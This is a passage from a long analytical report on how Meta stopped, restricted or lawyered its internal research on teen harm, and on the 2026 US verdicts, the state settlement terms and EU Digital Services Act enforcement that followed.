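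The dispute matters more for some remedies than for others. If the sceptics are right, Zuckerberg's decision on filters was defensible and hiding likes would have achieved little, as Instagram's own test suggested. The case for private accounts depends less on the dispute, because an unwanted sexual message to a 13-year-old is a harm whether or not it affects a depression score. The company knew by the summer of 2021 that such messages were common, so leaving existing teenage accounts public for another three years is hard to justify even if the sceptics are right.

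## How research was stopped, restricted or discredited

Instagram's researchers finished the studies of teenagers described above, even where managers shelved their recommendations. Other research at Meta ended early or had findings removed by a lawyer. People rarely write down bad motives, so it helps to compare Meta's stated reasons for these decisions with what else it was doing at the time.

### Project Mercury and the 2018 audit

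In 2020 Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of deactivating Facebook, in a project code-named Project Mercury. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Reuters relied on a November 2025 filing that quotes internal documents, submitted by Motley Rice, a law firm representing US school districts that are suing Meta.

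The plaintiffs claim that Meta then stopped further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. These may be the same objection. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do even if nothing has changed.

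Researchers can't solve this problem with a placebo, because people notice when they leave Facebook. "We don’t have a sugar pill for Facebook", the economist Matthew Gentzkow said (Nieman Lab, 2024). Gentzkow worked on the deactivation experiment that Meta supported around the 2020 election, which partly addressed the problem. The researchers paid one group $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks and a comparison group $25 to stay off for one week. Everyone had agreed in advance to accept either length, so both groups knew they were in a study of leaving Facebook.

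The published results are in the same direction as Mercury's, although the improvement from the longer break was very small. The comparison group in the election experiment also took a week off, as Mercury's participants did, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the first week. If Mercury found a large effect after one week, the tiny effect of six weeks would still be a reason to suspect that expectations had inflated Mercury's result.

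That would justify improving the study rather than ending it. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. It also accepted the same weakness in the election experiment, where it deactivated the accounts itself and one of its scientists, Winter Mason, co-wrote the first paper, Nieman Lab reports. That experiment also counts in Meta's favour, because it means the company didn't refuse to test whether leaving Facebook helps people. Clegg said Meta had no authority to restrict the election project's findings, whether or not they were favourable, a protection Mercury's researchers didn't have.

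Some staff objected at the time. One researcher wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison", a narrower claim than one about depression. Another employee's comparison with tobacco companies became the most quoted line in the filing. *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, has the fuller wording, in which the employee asks whether Meta would look like those companies "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The "if" suggests the employee was thinking ahead, possibly before the results were in.

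The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury makes that answer look evasive, but it studied Facebook users in general and would not have settled the question unless it had included enough teenage girls.

If the plaintiffs have the sequence right, ending Mercury was suppression by the definition used here. The method had a real flaw, but Meta could have published the results with that caveat, just as it published its Instagram slides with caveats a year later. In its notes on those slides, Meta complained that surveys can't establish cause and effect, but it had already stopped a study designed to do so. The documents behind the filing were not public when Reuters reported on it, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

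An earlier proposal never became a study. In the autumn of 2018, employees suggested a public audit of Facebook features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplaying video, notifications about likes and endless scrolling. *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* reports that employees wanted outside experts to give the audit credibility. One candidate was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and prominent critic of the industry, but some employees worried that he might recommend changes the product teams would not make. A planning document listed possible benefits, including better well-being for users and a chance to "preempt any regulations", and gave a possible loss of engagement as a risk.

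Meta never carried out the audit. Its spokeswoman, Liza Crenshaw, said that other research on the subject had informed parental controls and default settings for teenagers, and that staff had met other academics in the field. In May 2019 the company published its 2018 survey of users who found their Facebook use hard to control. According to The Tech Oversight Project, a further 55 per cent of users fell into a "mild" category in the internal results.

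A survey can measure how many people struggle to control their use, whereas an audit of features might have identified what to change. But companies often turn down research proposals, and the released documents don't give a reason for dropping this one. The concerns about Harris and engagement are grounds for suspicion, but not enough to call the decision suppression.

### The email of September 2021

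The Wall Street Journal published its article on Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021. The next day, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that recent events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email through discovery, and a court unsealed it in early 2026. The fullest account is a report by The Verge, which the blog Digitpatrox reposted as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

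Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this approach had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube, Twitter and Snap did much the same to a lesser degree. Meta, by contrast, reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which made it look as if it had more.

The comparison with Apple was weak. AppleInsider pointed out that Apple had commissioned studies of child sexual abuse material around that time, and that a private messaging service is very different from a public social network. The Verge's reporters noted that other platforms had also published safety research, such as the well-being index that Snap started in 2022.

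Some coverage also went further than Zuckerberg's email. The 9to5Mac headline *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* attributes a firm view to him, and Hughes and Swift (2026) write in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that he asked whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms. In the published passages of the email, he asked whether to change the approach and said Meta deserved praise for studying these problems.

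Two vice-presidents at Meta wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan called trying to understand the issues "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting research to areas with a clear correlation between a problem and the use of Meta's products. This is circular, because the company would need to do the research to find out where the correlations are. David Ginsberg largely agreed with Olivan and added that internal research was important for making a good product.

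A few days later Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, set out a range of options. Meta could centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics and so control who saw their work, or go as far as disbanding them and hiring outside firms when it needed research. Rosen called this a preliminary exercise. The executives chose to centralise and planned to announce the change soon after Mosseri testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced the change before he testified.

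Meta kept doing research, including a study of teenagers in the 2023–24 school year, and Stone said in response to the unsealed email that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research". Companies also have ordinary reasons to restrict confidential material after a leak. Still, Meta centralised its research because the findings had embarrassed it, and centralised research reaches fewer of the engineers and designers who could act on it, so the change counts as a mild form of suppression.

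### Lawyers and the wording of findings

The subject line of Zuckerberg's email ended with "privileged and confidential". In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential requests for legal advice, and the answers, out of court, so that they aren't afraid to be honest with their lawyers. The protection depends on the purpose of the communication, so marking an email "privileged" or copying in a lawyer isn't enough.

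Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, the former Meta researchers who testified to the Senate in September 2025 about children in virtual reality, said that lawyers embedded in research teams demanded the destruction of sensitive findings and barred researchers from using words such as "illegal", according to After Babel, which Haidt co-writes. MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025) reports that they also described changes to Meta's policy on legal privilege after the Facebook Files. Meta rejected their account and said it had approved many studies of safety and well-being in its virtual reality division.

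Messages between other Meta researchers support the claim about editing, but not the claim about destruction. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta over teenagers' mental health, sought four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023. Judge Yvonne Williams read them and described their contents in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about Meta's knowledge that teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

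Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The District only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof. Williams added that whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct "is not a question before the Court". Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

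The fourth document appears to be connected to a chat from 7 July 2023 that jurors saw at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. MLex (2026) reports that Instagram's well-being team had prepared slides for Mosseri and the head of product, Max Eulenstein. According to the slides, teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. At least six lawyers edited the slides and removed figures like these. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply".

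One team member, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She then pasted an instruction from an in-house lawyer to get the slides "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for Eulenstein or Mosseri. The instruction is direct evidence of why the lawyers were editing, unlike her guess, which proves little.

Mosseri testified that the chat was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said that when material was removed from the beginning of the presentation, the team put it back in later. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts. If he is right, the executives saw what they needed, and the edits mainly affected what a court or regulator might find. Even so, the lawyers had tried to narrow a safety briefing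 because of what the findings might mean in court, which is suppression by the definition used here, though it was partly unsuccessful.

Courts have disagreed about whether Meta could keep such exchanges secret. *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a judge in California refused to stop a former researcher from giving testimony that Meta considered privileged. But *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang rejected the argument that the crime-fraud exception applied to an employee's messages with lawyers about changing a slide deck.

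In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta's appeal. Because that standard is so demanding, the decision doesn't fully endorse Williams's reasoning. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the trial judge in Oakland, released the redacted parts of the July 2023 chat on different grounds. She held that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which privilege doesn't cover, so she didn't need to find that anyone had committed fraud.

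### The notes about Jonathan Haidt

More documents became public on 23 October 2026, after further argument over privilege. They included notes from meetings at Meta about Haidt. Atkins (2026), of the legal news service Law360, reports that the notes contain a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. Atkins also reports that the company had rejected internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

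The relevant entry is dated 7 March 2023, a few weeks after Haidt began publishing more of his research reviews in his newsletter. Curtiss Cobb, then Meta's vice-president of research, came up with the idea of discrediting him in the media, according to *Meta tegen Haidt*, Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch summary of the coverage. Staff discussed a "whisper strategy" and how to make other academics angry with him. One hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had criticised Haidt's work on his blog.

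The notes do not show that anyone carried out the plan. They contain typos and abbreviations and may record only first ideas, according to UA.News' *Meta discussed turning academics against Haidt*, which summarises The Verge's reporting. Meta did not immediately comment to The Verge. Gelman says nobody from Facebook or Meta has contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, another of Haidt's critics, wrote in a post that Meta has never approached her to influence what she says in public. She was responding to a newspaper article that she believed had suggested otherwise.

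Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. Odgers's sceptical research dates from 2020, three years before the meeting, so the meeting can't have inspired it. Heer sensibly points out that Meta may have tried to sway academics and that Haidt's evidence may still be weaker than he believes. The notes are evidence about Meta's intentions, not about whether social media harms teenagers.

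They may still damage research on that question. Readers now have a reason to suspect any academic who finds small effects, even one with no connection to Meta. A company that discusses recruiting independent critics makes their criticism less believable, even if it never contacts them.

### Closing the view from outside

When a company restricts its own research, outsiders can fill some of the gap if they can get data. For years, many used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists used it to list the posts with the most engagement, which often embarrassed the company. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

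Meta said that CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data. The library includes figures that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts for posts. But academics and non-profit researchers have to apply for access, and most newsrooms that had used CrowdTangle did not qualify. The change therefore excluded many of the people who had used CrowdTangle to check on Meta day by day. Without internal documents about the decision, it is hard to say whether this exclusion was the aim or a side effect.

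Meta had previously blocked outside researchers from scraping (collecting data automatically from its pages) and disabled some of their accounts, CJR reports. A data-sharing project it launched in 2018 produced very little usable information, and some of that was significantly flawed. Privacy explains part of this caution. In a post on the 2020 election project, Clegg quoted its lead researchers, who wrote that public concern and privacy laws had led platforms to restrict data that academics once used.

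That project gave outsiders much better access, but on the company's terms. Michael Wagner, who observed it independently, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but told Tech Policy Press that the project was not a model for the future because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta". Outsiders can miss changes such as the emergency settings that altered the ranked feed during the experiments.

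### The penalty for knowing

In October 2021 Zuckerberg made a public version of the argument in his email. He wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* that attacking companies that study their own effects amounts to telling them that "it's safer not to look at all". Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* reported a similar complaint from employees, who asked why nobody was demanding internal research from YouTube, Twitter or TikTok.

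The argument was self-serving, but the incentive is real. A company that studies harm creates evidence that others can use against it, while one that doesn't may look clean. Suppose a company cares only about money. It gains from a study when

p · B > c + p · q · L

In an invented example, a study costs $1 million (c) and has a 50 per cent chance of finding harm (p). If it finds harm, the company gains $20 million from finding out (B), but there is a 20 per cent chance (q) that the findings become public and the company loses an extra $200 million in damages and reputation because it knew (L). The expected gain is $10 million and the expected cost is $21 million, so the company is better off not running the study.

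But L depends on what the company does next. The most damaging documents show that researchers found a problem and managers did nothing about it. If prompt action would cut L to $30 million, the expected cost falls to $4 million and the study is worth doing. A company can therefore avoid much of the penalty by fixing what it finds. However, a fix may reduce engagement, which makes B smaller or even negative. No company can adopt every recommendation either, and a lawyer can make rejecting any of them look callous.

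A company's public statements also affect its legal risk. New Mexico's case rests on the claim that Meta called its platforms safe while its own research indicated otherwise. A company that had never done the research could make the same statement with less risk, because it would have no study of its own that contradicted it. A company that published its findings would also be safer from a charge of deception, though not from other claims.

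There is some evidence that companies are penalized for researching harm. Reuters reported that the school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snap were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that the company with the most research suffers most. The difference could also be because Meta behaved worse, or because Haugen's leak showed lawyers which documents to ask for.

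### Could the rules reward looking?

One remedy is a legal duty to study harm. If every large platform had to do this research, none would look worse merely for having it, and managers could not choose to avoid it. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year. But a company can satisfy a vague duty with a study too small to find anything. A simple experiment needs about 9,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one the election experiment found for Instagram (0.041 standard deviations). With 500 in each group, the chance is about 10 per cent. A useful duty would have to specify the sample size and the outcomes, and require companies to register studies before they start, so that the public could see if a company stopped one like Mercury.

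Another proposal is to protect safety research from use in lawsuits. A US federal rule of evidence already gives similar protection to repairs. Plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make one. Extending the rule to research would directly lower L and remove the lawyers' reason for editing slides.

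Broad protection from discovery would have kept much of the evidence about Instagram and teenagers out of court, including studies the company did not act on. A narrower rule could protect a study only if the company publishes it within a set period, for example a year, and leave the company's later decisions about it open to discovery. Researchers could then write plainly about their findings, and managers would still be accountable for how they responded.

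Legally guaranteed access for outsiders would deal with the problem Wagner identified, because a company couldn't withdraw it when the results became awkward. Such access would need strict privacy rules, since the data researchers want most, such as what a particular teenager saw and how she felt afterwards, are also the most sensitive. Even with access to every post, outsiders couldn't randomly assign users to a different ranking, so testing how the feed affects users would require the company to run the experiment or let someone else run it.

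## What courts and regulators forced

In August 2026 Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default, more than seven years after it first tested the idea. The change was part of a settlement with nearly every US state, reached in the second week of a trial. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states had relied heavily on Meta's own research. The lawsuits won changes that Meta's researchers had failed to get, but they also gave other companies a reason to worry about what their own researchers might write down.

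### From the leak to the courtroom

State attorneys general began a joint investigation of Instagram in 2021, the year of Haugen's leak, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*. In October 2023, 33 of them jointly sued Meta in federal court. Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023) reports that they accused it of publishing "profoundly misleading public reports" to play down the effects of its platforms. The lawsuit gave the states access to Meta's documents through discovery.

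Some disclosures concerned the settings of individual tools. Plaintiffs claim, according to a summary by the Tech Oversight Project, that Meta's software did not automatically delete posts glorifying self-harm unless it was 94 per cent certain that they broke the rules. Outsiders had no other way of learning this figure. Meta says that the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations. A high threshold also spares innocent posts, such as those by people describing their recovery, so the figure doesn't prove neglect.

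The plaintiffs still had to overcome Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts and that defeated the Rohingya women's claim. Because of it, a family can't win by proving that Instagram showed their daughter a stranger's post about self-harm. Lawyers therefore concentrated on what the companies themselves had said and built. Section 230 doesn't cover Meta's own statements about safety. The plaintiffs also argued that autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed with no end) were product defects, because they keep people watching regardless of what the posts contain. The states added a claim that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

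Judges have disagreed about which platform features count as design and which count as publishing. In 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, held that Meta's alleged campaign of deception fell readily within state consumer law, according to her order on FindLaw. But she held that Section 230 barred the states from challenging infinite scroll and the display of likes, though not filters that alter a user's appearance, according to Forsal's *Meta świadomie uzależniła dzieci od platform społecznościowych*, a Polish summary of Bloomberg's report. In a separate case in a Los Angeles state court, the plaintiff's lawyers centred their argument on infinite scroll and autoplay. The companies repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

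Meta tried to use Section 230 once more before the states' trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed its appeal and refused to postpone the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

### The verdicts of 2026

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that they had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and found Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent, according to CBS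 News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

The companies blamed difficulties at home and school, and Meta said none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause. One of her former therapists testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". The jurors were not unanimous, and they only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Their verdict concerns one person, so it can't settle the researchers' dispute about average effects on teenagers.

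Meta's share is $4.2 million, which the company earns in about 11 minutes. The case mattered because thousands of similar ones were pending. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. ABC News reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and that Google said YouTube would appeal too.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury ruled against Meta in a child-safety case brought by New Mexico. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed penalties of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the court also ordered stronger safeguards against adults who target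 children in private messages, and banned romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. Meta said after the March verdict that it would appeal.

New Mexico's largest award, $25 billion, came from a different lawsuit. The state sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. The claims also covered what Meta told the public about its efforts against misinformation and hate speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). On 25 September 2026 the jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. It counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying those 26 statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them.

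At $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have exceeded $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion, or a little under $600 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* reports that legal experts expect Meta to challenge how the violations were counted, because the state didn't have to prove that anyone had read a given statement. Law professor Eric Goldman, who had also criticised the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the Rohingya case, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Meta called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said it would win on appeal. The objection to the counting is a good one, so until the appeals are over, $25 billion isn't a reliable measure of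 what misleading the public costs a company.

### Settling before the documents come out

A second Los Angeles trial was due to cover the claims of two more teenagers, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi. TikTok and YouTube settled with both in advance. Meta settled with one days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snapchat's owner, Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Earlier, the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies, and the two teenagers whose cases came up after Kaley's had either settled or dropped their claims.

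The terms are confidential, but Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources for the total Meta paid the two teenagers. Bloomberg counted about 9,800 personal injury cases still pending against the four companies. If Meta paid $3.5 million in each, the total would be about $34 billion, twice the maximum of its August settlement with the states. The real figure will probably be much lower, because some cases don't involve Meta and many will fail or settle for less.

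*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner and critic of Snap, thinks the company settled because it feared what its internal documents would reveal. Snap might equally have feared an unpredictable jury. Whatever the motive, a settlement ends the public presentation of evidence. The public learned of the July 2023 chat about lawyers editing a safety briefing because the states' case against Meta reached a courtroom. No comparable record exists for Snap or TikTok, so outsiders know much less about what their researchers found.

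### What Meta agreed to in August

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they were seeking roughly $200 billion. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

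About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion settlement is guaranteed, and the rest depends on what Meta's rivals do. The total includes $459 million for Cambridge Analytica claims unrelated to teenagers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. Texas made its own deal, worth up to $1.335 billion, which accounts for most of the gap between $17.1 billion and the $18.59 billion in Meta's quarterly results. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

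The product changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describe the main changes, which appear below beside related work Meta had already done or considered.

| Term | On by default? | Earlier work inside the company |
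|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with prompts every 15 minutes | Yes | Prompts to interrupt long sessions, suggested in 2018 |
| No access to feeds, stories or reels from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | Overnight muting of notifications in Teen Accounts, 2024 |
| Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Yes | Notifications about likes, on the list for an audit proposed in 2018 |
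| Like counts hidden | Yes | Project Daisy, tested in 2019 |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up | Yes | Permanent ban on surgery filters, proposed in 2019 |
| Feed without personal recommendations | No | More posts from close friends, recommended in 2021 |
| Autoplay switched off | No | Autoplay, on the list for the 2018 audit |

Only a parent can lift the two-hour time limit or the night block. Neither applies to private messages, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the time limit. Most terms last for ten years, but the time limit and night block are binding for only five unless other platforms adopt similar rules, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

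Some of the settlement's terms go further than the staff proposals. Project Daisy hid the likes on other people's posts, and the settlement also hides those on a teenager's own. Other terms change little, because Meta already kept teenagers' accounts private and blocked teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters. The settlement also requires Meta to answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. But by Béjar's figures, users reported only 1 per cent of their bad experiences, so fast replies will help few teenagers unless the new reporting tools lead many more to report.

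The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It also leaves the personalised feed on by default, which Gioino reports disappointed Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Often, few people use controls over ranking, so the alternative feed may well have little effect. The 2024 ruling on Section 230 can't fully explain these gaps, because it also barred claims about like counts, which are hidden under the settlement.

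The terms seem to favour changes that are easy to write down and check. An auditor can confirm that Instagram locks a teenager out at midnight. A duty to show girls less of the celebrity content that Instagram's researchers linked to appearance comparison might do more for body image, but it would be much harder to draft and enforce. Hiding like counts is easy to enforce, but in Instagram's own test it did not make young users feel better.

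EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects to the remedies. Meta will have to estimate the age of every user in the participating states, and parents who supervise an account will receive the usernames of everyone their child messages. The settlement limits how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult (3 to 10 per cent, depending on age and method, once the limits are fully in force), but not how often it may mistake an adult for a teenager. EFF also fears that a state could use the rules on age-appropriate content to press Meta to hide posts about sexual health or abortion. These drawbacks are real, and a teenager with an unsafe home could suffer most from them.

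### Who will see the results

An independent auditor will judge whether the measures work. It has access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can report concerns to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports apparently have to stay confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the underlying data. The auditor's work ends after its fifth report, although most of Meta's duties last for ten years. The auditor can demand only non-privileged information, so if lawyers edit a safety presentation before executives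 see it, as they did in July 2023, the auditor may get only the edited version.

The settlement requires Meta to keep doing research. According to EFF, Meta must "regularly evaluate the prevalence of Teen User exposure to Harmful Experiences" and give the auditor the data. This resembles what Béjar wanted in 2021, if Meta surveys teenagers as he did and doesn't just count views of rule-breaking posts.

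Meta must also give the auditor data on how teenagers respond to the new pauses. The states would therefore not need a lawsuit to obtain figures such as the share of teenagers who used "Take a Break" (1.8 per cent). A separate order forbids Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features, and the attorneys general can enforce it without proving a new breach of consumer law, according to the National Law Review.

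Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that Meta will also set up an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent. This could help outside researchers connect what teenagers see with how they feel. But teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and the foundation's studies will have to account for that.

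### Europe's duty to look

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has made research a legal duty for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each platform must assess how its design and ranking contribute to certain risks, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and publish reports on the assessment and the audit, from which it may remove confidential material. It must also keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request.

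The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025 figures. A company can be fined for assessing its risks badly, so not knowing about a risk is no defence. But the company chooses its own methods and could leave a study with unfavourable findings out of the assessment.

The DSA also gives outside researchers who study these risks the right to request public data, such as posts and their view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that the platform doesn't publish. In principle, their access no longer depends on the platform's permission.

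Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly because it suspected that the company was winding down CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement in an election year. Meta provided temporary election dashboards but still closed CrowdTangle that August. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data, which Meta disputed. That December the Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, on three grounds that included obstructing researchers.

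In February 2026 the Commission made another provisional finding, this time on addictive design. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommendations could harm users, including children. TikTok rejected the finding. Unlike in the American cases, the Commission didn't need a leaked study showing that TikTok knew of the harm, because it could object to the inadequate assessment itself.

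### Does liability produce fixes or silence?

The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuits changed Meta's products. Executives had declined for years to hide like counts by default, but agreed to do so eight days into a trial. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". Even Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced voluntarily in September 2024, came almost a year after the states sued.

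In hindsight, the sums are large enough to change a launch decision. Project Daisy would have cost Instagram roughly $200 million a year, while the guaranteed payments to the states average about $1.2 billion a year. Launching Daisy by default would not alone have prevented the lawsuit, and a manager in 2020 would have thought such a bill very unlikely. The Center for Digital Democracy, in *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, calculates that even the full $17 billion amounts to about ten days' profit a year. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called it "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow", according to Texas Public Radio.

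Evidence also supports the argument that liability gives companies a reason to stop researching harm. Zuckerberg reconsidered Meta's approach to research within a day of the first story about teenage girls, and lawyers later removed findings from a safety briefing. But the strength of this incentive depends on the kind of claim. In a negligence case, the test is what a reasonably careful company would have done, so a company that avoids research can still lose. The school districts' allegations against Google were mostly less detailed than those against Meta, yet the Los Angeles jury held YouTube 30 per cent responsible.

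Punitive damages and deception claims depend much more on what the company knew. Half of Kaley's award was punitive, and New Mexico's entire $25 billion penalty was for misleading statements. A company can lower that risk by doing less research and saying less, and a deception case can't stop it from doing so.

The August settlement requires Meta to measure harm to teenagers every year, so Meta can no longer respond to legal risk by ending the measurements. For that reason, the settlement's research terms may matter more in the long run than the hidden likes. However, the settlement doesn't cover claims by families and school districts. ComplexDiscovery points out that those plaintiffs may be able to obtain the records Meta creates for the auditor, and they could then use each annual measurement as evidence. Meta can still limit that risk by choosing narrow questions and cautious wording,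 and the auditor will have to watch for both.

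## Whether competition explains the outcome

Some of what Meta agreed to in August 2026 depends on companies that did not sign the agreement. Meta will tighten its limits on teenagers, and pay the states about $5 billion more, only if TikTok, YouTube and perhaps Snapchat accept similar duties. Meta's reason, given in its *Open letter to TikTok and YouTube to join us in supporting teens* (2026), is that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another".

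The argument from competition is that each platform would accept a safety change if its rivals made it too, but won't make it alone because users would leave. If that is right, a rule for the whole industry would have a large effect, while replacing the managers would make little difference. AI developers make a similar argument about racing one another.

### A two-company example

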